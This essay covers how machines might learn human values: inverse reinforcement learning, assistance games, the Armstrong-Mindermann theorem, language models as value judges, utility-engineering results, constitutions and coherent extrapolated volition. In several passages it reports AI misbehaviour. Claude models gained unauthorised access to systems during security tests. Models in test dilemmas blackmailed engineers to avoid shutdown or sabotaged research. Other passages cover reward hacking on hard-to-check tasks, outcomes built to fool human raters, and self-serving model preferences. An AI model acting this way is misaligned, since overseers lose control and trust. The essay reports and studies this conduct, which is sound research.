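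In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. A machine that merely copied a driver would repeat his wrong turns, but one that inferred he was trying to reach the airport could find a better route.

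The inference requires an assumption about how people choose. If the machine assumes that people always pick the best option, it has to treat every slip as deliberate. Many researchers instead assume noisy rationality, which means that people pick better options more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of option a to the person, the sum covers all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks better ones. Suppose β is 1 and someone chooses coffee 73% of the time and tea 27%. The machine infers that coffee is worth about 1 unit more to her than tea, because the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1.

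This formula allows for random mistakes but not repeated ones, so a chess beginner who falls into the same trap in every game would appear to want to fall into it.

### Assistance games

In 2016, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues turned the inference into a two-player game, which Russell now calls an assistance game. The human and the machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The machine starts with probabilities for the goals she might have and revises them as she acts. Because its reward depends on her real goal rather than its current guess, it has a reason to ask her questions and to let her stop it.

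Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking her has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. If the machine asks, and she approves the plan only when it is good, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected utility of asking is 6 − 14e, which is better than doing nothing as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

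The machine has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 8.5, while asking someone who answers wrongly 10% of the time is worth 8.45, so the machine would go ahead without her. That is fine if it has learned her goal correctly, but if it has misread her, its confidence removes the safeguard of asking. The design therefore depends on how the machine interprets what she does.

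### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can settle this interpretation. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R records what she wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions, with all her skill, ignorance and bias. Together they produce her policy π, the rule that gives her action in every situation:

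p(R) = π

The machine can observe only the human's behaviour, π. For any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour.

Consider a gambler who always bets on red at roulette. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent lover of red | To bet on red | He picks the best option by his own standards | Help him bet on red |
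| Incompetent hater of red | To avoid red | He picks the worst option by his own standards | Keep him away from red |
| Reflex | Nothing in particular | He bets on red whatever he wants | Nothing, since no outcome matters to him |

Suppose betting on red is worth 1 to the lover and −1 to the hater, and betting on black is worth 0 to both. The lover picks the option with the higher value and the hater picks the one with the lower value, so both bet on red.

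Watching him for longer does not help. Suppose that one night black pays double and he switches to black. The machine can conclude that he loves black on such nights, that he hates it then, or that his reflex has an exception. It can fit any complete record of behaviour by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person did in each situation. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because his answer is more behaviour, and a man who hated red but reliably did the opposite of what he wanted would also claim to love it.

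When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that reproduces π must contain the information in π, so it cannot be much shorter than π. Each of the three explanations of the gambler's behavior adds only a few lines to π, so all three are among the simplest.

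The true explanation also has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

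Most people would guess instead that the gambler wants money and thinks red is lucky. This explanation takes longer to write down, because it must specify how strong the superstition is and when he would give it up. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are generally longer than the silly ones, but they offer this as a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

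### Assumptions that restore an answer

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about wants and rationality that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the possibility that the gambler hates red. If we assume that sincere regret reveals a loss, we can test whether he cares about red by closing the table and seeing whether he regrets it. To conclude that he wants money, we also have to assume that a belief in lucky colours is a mistake rather than a taste.

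Some researchers build such assumptions into their algorithms by specifying a bias, such as short-sighted planning, and having the machine estimate the bias and the preferences together. Others start by assuming noisy rationality, then adjust their model of the planner to fit the data.

A machine could also examine how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, he bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to win because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To use that difference as evidence, the machine must identify which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires further assumptions.

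All these assumptions come from human judgment, which varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choice problems, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the designer still has to make some decisions that learning was supposed to make unnecessary, such as whether someone's aversion to regret is a value or an error.

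The assumption that people don't deliberately frustrate their own goals is easy to state, and few people would dispute it. It is harder to specify how their choices depart from what they value. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To infer how much someone really values the chocolate from what she would pay, a machine would have to estimate the size of that effect for her.

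An assistance game needs the same assumptions, because the machine has to treat the human's actions as evidence of what she values. Earlier work argued that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conclude that if someone chooses badly enough, the most helpful robot would stop letting her choose.

### Language models as judges of outcomes

Language models acquire many of these assumptions from text. Novels, advice columns and court judgments are full of explanations of what people wanted and how they went wrong. A current model's answer about the gambler will probably be that he hopes to win and has a superstition about red. This is consistent with the theorem, because developers who use the answer are still assuming that people's explanations of one another are broadly right, even though they don't have to write those explanations by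 hand.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made specifying human values easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had expected. He distinguished between a machine understanding human values, providing a function that people can use to evaluate outcomes, and caring about those values. Understanding does not guarantee a usable function, since a machine that understands could lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that year, would answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's, and expected later models to close the gap. Developers could then use such a model as an adequate "human value function" and try to build a machine that maximised it.

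Barnett's evidence concerned the second achievement. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that advanced machines would fail to understand people. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the story in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares blamed the flood on everything Mickey's objective left out. In his story of the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky likewise emphasised how many judgments a safe wish must contain. Barnett took these to be the judgments an ordinary person would make, and objected to any later demand for a higher standard.

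Soares replied that ordinary cases had never been the difficulty. A model may correctly answer that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But specifying values for a superintelligence means finding concepts that remain good when something optimises them very hard, and people's answers to everyday dilemmas do not show which concepts those are. He did not think humans could state them directly either. Careful people could perhaps identify them indirectly, by describing a process of reflection, but small flaws in a model's imitation of human reflection could grow into large differences in the result.

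He also recalled Yudkowsky's argument that a machine that has learned from human ratings might be uncertain whether its goal is what people value or what they rate highly. It could test this by constructing an outcome that looks wonderful to people but isn't. People would rate it highly, and the machine would conclude that ratings were the goal.

Barnett answered that if ordinary people can identify goals that are safe to optimise, even indirectly or in groups, GPT-4 could nearly do so too. If they can't, he asked whether anyone can. He also asked for a specific task that humans could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028.

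The other reply, which Barnett attributes to both Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a machine can know what humans value without caring about it. Loosemore's critics had also argued this. Soares has long held that most of the difficulty lies in aiming a powerful mind at any chosen target. But this reply does not answer Barnett's claim about specification. If engineers could install any goal exactly as written, they could install the model's judgments as the goal, and the question is whether those would be safe to maximise.

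Barnett's proposal makes progress on the test of definability, because a trained model is a finite program that can score any description of an outcome, even one that uses words such as "friendship" and "dignity", which no one has managed to define in code. It does less well on desirability, because a judge as good as an ordinary person is still a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it. Suppose one plan in every million is disastrous but wrongly gets the judge's highest score. Someone who shows the judge a hundred plans will probably never notice, but a machine that searches a billion will find about a thousand of these mistakes and may choose one of them over every good plan. The description given to the judge can also omit what is wrong with an outcome.

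Models have improved greatly since 2023, and they understand ordinary instructions, as Barnett expected. Their conduct also supports the reply that a model can know what people value without caring about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without some of their usual safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

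### Preferences that nobody chose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences of their own that fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They then fitted a formula in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ(x):

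P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ turns the gap between the two averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variations are 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, and ratings of gambles came closer to the expected utility of the prizes. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

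Some of the preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's utility for saving N people from a given country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" fitted utility curves to the choices GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, made between pairs of outcomes. The curves implied that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. A developer who used it as a value function could therefore get different answers from direct questions and forced comparisons, and would have to decide which to trust.

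There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. Forced choices prevent a model from answering that two lives matter equally. The logarithm also turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b, so a difference of only 2.3a produces a tenfold rate. Few cycles are likely when many of the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid. The method also assumes noisy rationality, so the theorem about the gambler applies to it too.

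The researchers also tried to change a model's preferences. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of citizens with profiles from US census data, then trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. No actual citizens took part, so the result shows that training can move a model towards a chosen target, but not that people would accept that target.

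Larger models also had more similar preferences, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping text. Asking several models to judge an outcome may therefore be a less independent check than it appears. Such preferences are also not always obvious. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower probabilities to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI.

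### Written constitutions

Anthropic also gives Claude its values in writing, through a constitution that describes in ordinary language how the model should act and why. The constitution doesn't assign a number to every outcome, and it relies on the model to understand its words, so it would have been useless to the literal-minded genie. This approach combines telling and learning, because people write the principles and training has to teach the model to apply them to cases the principles don't mention.

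Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on texts discussing such a document, a written specification, before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values, depending on which specification the texts discussed. This was possible because the examples, like the gambler's bets, fitted more than one set of values.

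*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of teaching a model good conduct. Each test put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

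A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with the constitution, worked as well with about 1/28 as much text. This training also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Having Claude revise each answer to fit the constitution more closely was important, since the rate was 19% without this step. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

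These results suggest that models generalise better from reasons than from actions alone. The results come mostly from older and smaller Claude models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also found that what a model reported as Claude's beliefs differed from what it reported as its own.

Other researchers doubt that a good character will last through the rest of training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much current misbehaviour to rewards for work that merely looks successful on tasks that are hard to check, and finds that character training does not overcome this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. The essay *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that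 a character that has gone through extensive reinforcement learning will not resemble a person with the same traits, because humans learn so differently.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. His colleague Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the gains Kutasov and colleagues measured, since they too found that the most direct training carried over badly. But poor generalization is a serious problem for teaching a superintelligence human values by example, because many of its most important decisions would be unlike anything in its training.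 Testing may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder for developers to see why a model behaved well.

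## Extrapolated volition: what people would want if better informed

A machine that learned human values perfectly from what people say and do would also learn their mistakes and prejudices. Its designers could instead tell it to work out and pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity, giving a machine a procedure for finding out what to value, rather than a list of values. The ancient Greeks could have used such a procedure without foreseeing that later generations would reject slavery.

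The procedure must be exact enough for a machine to follow. Yudkowsky explained this requirement in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013). Suppose a philosophy student tells a chess programmer that her program should play good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones that nobody will later regret. This advice is too vague to program, but she can use the definition that a good move leads to a win whatever the opponent does. No computer can check every possible game, but she knows what her program should approximate. Yudkowsky wanted an equally usable definition of what people would want.

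### Decisions and volitions

Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, he still wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as distinct from his decision. In a case this simple, a machine can extrapolate the volition by keeping Fred's goals and replacing his beliefs with more accurate ones. Suppose Fred values the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and is 80% sure that the diamond is in box A. The machine has looked inside and puts the chance at 1%.

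| Whose beliefs | Expected utility of box A | Expected utility of box B |
|---|---|---|
| Fred's | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The machine's | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The machine must first separate what Fred wants from what he believes, and the case of the gambler showed that it cannot do this from behaviour alone. Yudkowsky imagined that the machine would have a detailed model of Fred's mind, perhaps from a complete scan of his brain, but it would still need assumptions about which parts of the model represent his goals.

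Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to help him. The machine could advise him to ask for box B, let him look inside, move the diamond to box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he learns to be more careful.

Extrapolation becomes much harder when the question is far from anything Fred has thought about. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code Fred's volition would choose for a friendly AI. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different educations would produce different Freds, who would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But he already has some wishes that bear on the question. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what the solar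 system or a paperclip is.

### The definition of coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. He defined it in what he called "poetic terms" and then explained each phrase:

- "Knew more": people would have the relevant facts, such as which box contains the diamond.
- "Thought faster": they would have more time and intelligence to apply to a problem. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
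- "Were more the people we wished we were": they would have less of the desires they would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, when really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
- "Had grown up farther together": they would develop by living and arguing with other people, not by reflecting alone in a padded cell.
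- The extrapolation "converges rather than diverges": where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the machine keeps the options open and waits for people to decide.
- Wishes "cohere rather than interfere": the machine acts on wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%.
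- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": people's own views determine which of their desires the process takes into account.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the process can rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far the machine should trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on unforeseeable events, her volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree at a short distance, need a long education before the answer seemed obvious at a medium distance, and find the answer incomprehensible at a long distance.

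Yudkowsky thought that people who help one another should stay close to what the other person currently wants, because humans are bad at extrapolating their friends' wishes and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, no one should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real will. A superintelligence could justify extrapolating further only because it could predict people much better than politicians can.

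It should also be easier for the machine to forbid something than to command it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken a command faster than they weaken a warning. When they become too great, the machine should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

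This caution is sensible, but Yudkowsky described the measures as ad hoc and gave no formula for weighing agreement against distance. The difference between forbidding and commanding also depends on what would happen if the machine did nothing. For example, a superintelligence that could cure a fatal disease might count the cure as an intervention, which needs wide agreement, or as preventing deaths, which needs less.

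### The initial dynamic and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky intended CEV to be only an "initial dynamic", a starting process that works out what people would want to put in its place. They might choose a different superintelligence, a constitution, or no such system at all. The programmers would therefore need a starting process good enough to find a better one, which is easier than finding the best one themselves.

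He revised part of the proposal two days after writing it. He had first required wide agreement before the machine could steer people towards any particular future, but he now worried that this requirement would be hard to remove, because removing it would also take a compromise. He concluded that such rules might suit a pleasant world but should not necessarily be part of the starting process. For similar reasons he opposed starting with a system that gave each person their own extrapolated wish. People could move from a collective process to an individual one, but separate individuals would have no way to go back and redesign the whole system.

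The starting process can still influence where humanity ends up. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final systems, each of which would be the best by its own standards. He was willing to accept any of them that made a good place to live, but someone would then have to judge which places are good.

One possible check is a person Yudkowsky called the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The programmers may stop the machine but not adjust the outcome until they like it, because they would then be choosing humanity's future themselves. Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three attempts. Choosing one of three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence.

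Yudkowsky pointed out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. Any future with much moral progress would contain something that horrifies people today, but a faulty process could also produce something horrifying, so the judge would have difficulty telling the two apart. According to Arbital, designers have to trade safety against temptation. Ancient Greeks who looked at the result of their own CEV might have rejected it because nobody in it died gloriously in combat, while Greeks who resisted the temptation to look might have missed an error that turned their world into paperclips. The predicted future might also contain something that manipulates whoever looks at it. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

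A judge would probably recognize a world of paperclips as a bad outcome, but would be much less reliable at deciding whether a strange future is a moral advance or a disaster, which is where CEV is most needed.

Yudkowsky later concluded that nobody should make CEV the goal of a first superintelligence. Arbital gives several reasons. The machine would pursue an open-ended mission without supervision, its goal would refer to itself, and even expressions such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. The designers might first need a machine that can learn goals, then teach it to understand instructions as they intend them, and only then instruct it to carry out CEV. They are unlikely to get all of this right on the first attempt. Their first system should instead perform a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and they could agree beforehand to try CEV afterwards.

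This change has more to do with engineering than with the choice of goal. We are assuming that engineers could install any goal exactly as written, so the order in which they built their machines would matter less. The remark that "know more" depends on values would still matter, because it applies to the definition itself.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had proposed similar accounts of what is good for a person long before 2004. The simplest account, that whatever you want is good for you, fails when you want to drink from a glass without knowing it contains bleach. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of his options. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant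 facts.

What a fully informed person would want for herself can differ from what her actual, less informed self should do. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would already know the time and have no desire to look it up. To avoid this problem, Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. In 1989, David Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that what we have reason to do is what a fully rational version of ourselves would advise us to do in our actual circumstances. He expected all fully rational people to give the same advice to anyone in the same circumstances,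 so there would be no spread between their answers. CEV does not depend on such complete agreement.

The philosopher Connie Rosati called such accounts ideal-adviser theories. Most of them are meant to define what is good for a person, so they must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Muehlhauser and Williamson think that an individual's extrapolated volition, which they call Personal CEV, can meet a lower standard, because it only has to help a machine find out what a person values accurately enough to lead to a good future. An objection that would refute a definition of value might therefore show only that the machine's method is tolerably inaccurate. But this defence needs an independent standard of accuracy, and there is none if an outcome is good only because people's extrapolated selves would choose it.

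### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal-adviser theories. One is that each person has too many ideal advisers. People's outlooks change over their lives, so someone's fully informed self at 20 may give different advice from their fully informed self at 60. Listening to only one would be arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to compare the strength of their preferences.

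Muehlhauser and Williamson think this applies equally to CEV. They suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This produces an answer, but one reader asked why a parliament should settle disagreements among one person's possible selves when few people accept it as the final way to compare different people's welfare. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he had always meant to evaluate a range of possible selves, and he thought only the available hardware limited their number.

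Sobel also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent years as a sceptic cannot experience a life of unquestioning faith as a lifelong believer does. To compare them, an adviser would have to live each life in turn, lose her memory after each, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be so unlike living it that she would still misjudge it, and that the process might drive her insane. Designers could require the adviser to be sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person would stay sane.

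A parliament avoids the amnesia because each member can live only one life. But then no member has the experience to compare its own life with all the others, so the members may misjudge what they are voting on. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad.

Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life is always the best way to judge it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not consider that a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer an adviser that knows how each life would feel but judges it by his current values. This deals with addiction but makes it harder for new experiences to correct those values. A commenter on the forum post *Against Utilitarianism* suggested finding out what informed people respond to, such as fun, intimacy,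 knowledge and autonomy, and consulting those facts directly. That would make the advisers unnecessary but bring back the problem of making a complete list of what people respond to.

Simulating lives in detail raises another problem, because the simulations might be conscious people whom the machine creates and then deletes. In 2004, Yudkowsky hoped that abstract predictions would be accurate enough. But he worried that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results or stop the extrapolation from starting. It might also prevent the machine from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are conscious.

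In Sobel's remaining objection, the adviser has become so used to a superb life that she thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead. People sometimes feel this way about the prospect of severe brain damage, and they may be judging the contrast with their present life more than the quality of the damaged one. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that a parliament does not clearly help, since all its members might share the bias.

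Yudkowsky attributes the bias to the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. Suppose the adviser's own life is worth 100, an ordinary life is worth 60 and death is worth 0. If she sees the ordinary life as a loss of 40 and doubles it, she gives it −80. If she also treats death as neutral, because the dead feel no loss, she will recommend death. But if she rates both on the original scale, she will prefer the ordinary life, 60 to 0. Yudkowsky argues that a machine would have to remove this kind of distortion anyway, because judging outcomes as gains and losses leads to circular preferences. Another commenter thought the adviser would recommend raising the ordinary person to her own level. These replies work well if the adviser's verdict comes from a distorted comparison, but they don't help if she sincerely believes an ordinary life is bad in itself.

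Rosati's 1995 objection is that the adviser may no longer be the same person. People's personalities affect what they can appreciate. Timidity may keep a woman from grasping the appeal of a dangerous life, just as recklessness may keep her from grasping the appeal of a quiet one. To understand both fully, she would need incompatible traits, or she would have to change so much that her present self has no obvious reason to take the resulting person's advice.

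CEV can partly answer this with a parliament, whose members could have different characters, so no single character would have to appreciate everything. Distance would also reduce the influence of advisers the present person could not understand. But if the machine discounts every adviser who differs greatly from her, it will also discount much of the moral progress that CEV was supposed to capture. Yudkowsky wanted to keep warnings from distant selves even when he would not follow their commands, so a distant self could still veto what the present person wants.

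### When the order of reflection matters

A person's conclusions may depend on the order in which she learns facts and hears arguments. Suppose Maya is unsure how to weigh freedom against security, and starts by giving each a weight of 0.5. One argument implies that freedom should have a weight of 1 because only freedom matters, and another implies that it should have a weight of 0 because only security matters. Maya takes an argument seriously only if the weight it implies for freedom is within 0.6 of her current one, and then she moves halfway towards it.

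| Path | Weight on freedom at the start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom argument first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Security argument first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whichever argument Maya hears first moves her far enough that she dismisses the other. Both versions of her have heard the same arguments, so full information does not make them agree. More time widens the gap, because hearing both arguments again moves the weights to 0.875 and 0.125.

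Suppose Maya is choosing between two futures. The open future scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and the sheltered future scores 3 and 9. After the first path, the open future is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 and the sheltered one 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5. After the second path, the open future is worth 3.5 and the sheltered one 7.5. So the order of two arguments determines which civilisation a machine would build for her. Averaging the two final weights would give 0.5, the weight she began with, so her reflection would have no effect on the machine's choice.

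Carlsmith argued in 2021 that the outcome of real reflection might depend on the path it takes, even in the long run. He imagined a novel that has no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learned this would have to decide whether her ideal self should read it. Before reading, she might see the book as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live.

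He also imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This adviser wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could understand, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubted he could tell whether the adviser had seen something precious or had stopped sharing his values.

Yudkowsky answers that the machine should act only where the extrapolations agree. Both versions of Maya prefer either future to extinction, so the machine would prevent extinction but would not choose between the open future and the sheltered one. In Arbital's example, a machine that found wide agreement against turning people into paperclips, but none about pizza toppings, would prevent the first and not intervene in the second. If it found no agreement even about paperclips, the designers should suspect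 a flaw in their method of extrapolation.

Yudkowsky expected a fair amount of agreement among people's extrapolated volitions. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes that better knowledge would correct. Others come from hatreds that people might not want their extrapolated selves to keep. He observed that the wishes of two groups who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add together. He also thought a rough prediction might be good enough in an emergency. For example, a machine might predict with 99% confidence that 78% to 82% of extrapolated people would support some measure, without being able to predict how any particular person would decide.

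He accepted that humanity might not want anything in this sense, and said that the machine must not force an agreement that does not exist. Designers could vary how far they extrapolate or change the order of the steps, but only within a small range of options. If they kept trying definitions until one produced an agreement, the result would depend more on their search than on what humanity wants.

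Acting only on agreement makes CEV much safer but less complete as a criterion. A utility function must rank every future, and agreement that extinction is bad does not rank the many futures in which people survive. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the machine to provide good enough emergency help and leave the rest to them, rather than maximise anything. Whether acting on agreement succeeds depends partly on which ways of changing a person's mind the designers include. If they include every process that could change Maya's mind, even brainwashing, some version of her will probably disagree with almost anything. Allowing only mild changes produces more agreement, but mainly by excluding the selves who would object.

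### Which changes count as improvements

To choose the paths, designers need to know which changes are improvements, and this seems to require the values they are trying to find. Even "know more" requires value judgments, because nobody can take in every fact, and someone has to decide which ones matter and how vividly to present them. "Extrapolate" likewise requires designers to distinguish growing up from being damaged. The novel that creates egoists gives its readers no false beliefs, so designers cannot exclude it just by requiring that beliefs be true.

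Carlsmith considered where such a standard could come from. Designers could choose it themselves, but their own values would then shape the result. They could follow each person's present views about how to reflect, but those views may conflict, and some people would choose a process that hid unwelcome facts from them. Or they could follow the views people would have after ideal reflection, but they would first need to know which reflection is ideal. It is also not enough that people approve of a process after going through it, because a procedure that made Fred love paperclips would also leave him glad to have gone through it.

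Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem in 2004. He agreed that you can't use an undefined word to define itself. For example, it doesn't help to ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. But he argued that you can start from your present self and ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. That slightly wiser self could then improve the definition, and the process could repeat.

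This breaks the logical circle, because each step uses a standard from the step before. But the first step still needs a standard, and Maya's case shows how much a small difference at the start can matter. Carlsmith also noticed that there is no natural place to stop. If designers define value as whatever ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought, someone can always propose a hundred copies and a longer time. He allowed that some vagueness may be harmless, since hardly any plausible ideal version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. He thinks ideal selves are better seen as advisers whom people may choose to follow than as authorities on what people already value. Whether they have that authority is part of the wider debate about moral truth.

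Muehlhauser and Bostrom's case for friendly AI also relies on what people would value under better conditions. In *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, Boyles and Joaquin (2020) object that programmers would have to specify infinitely many hypothetical conditions, that it is very hard to say which values are better than our present ones, and that nothing seems to connect the hypothetical conditions with better values.

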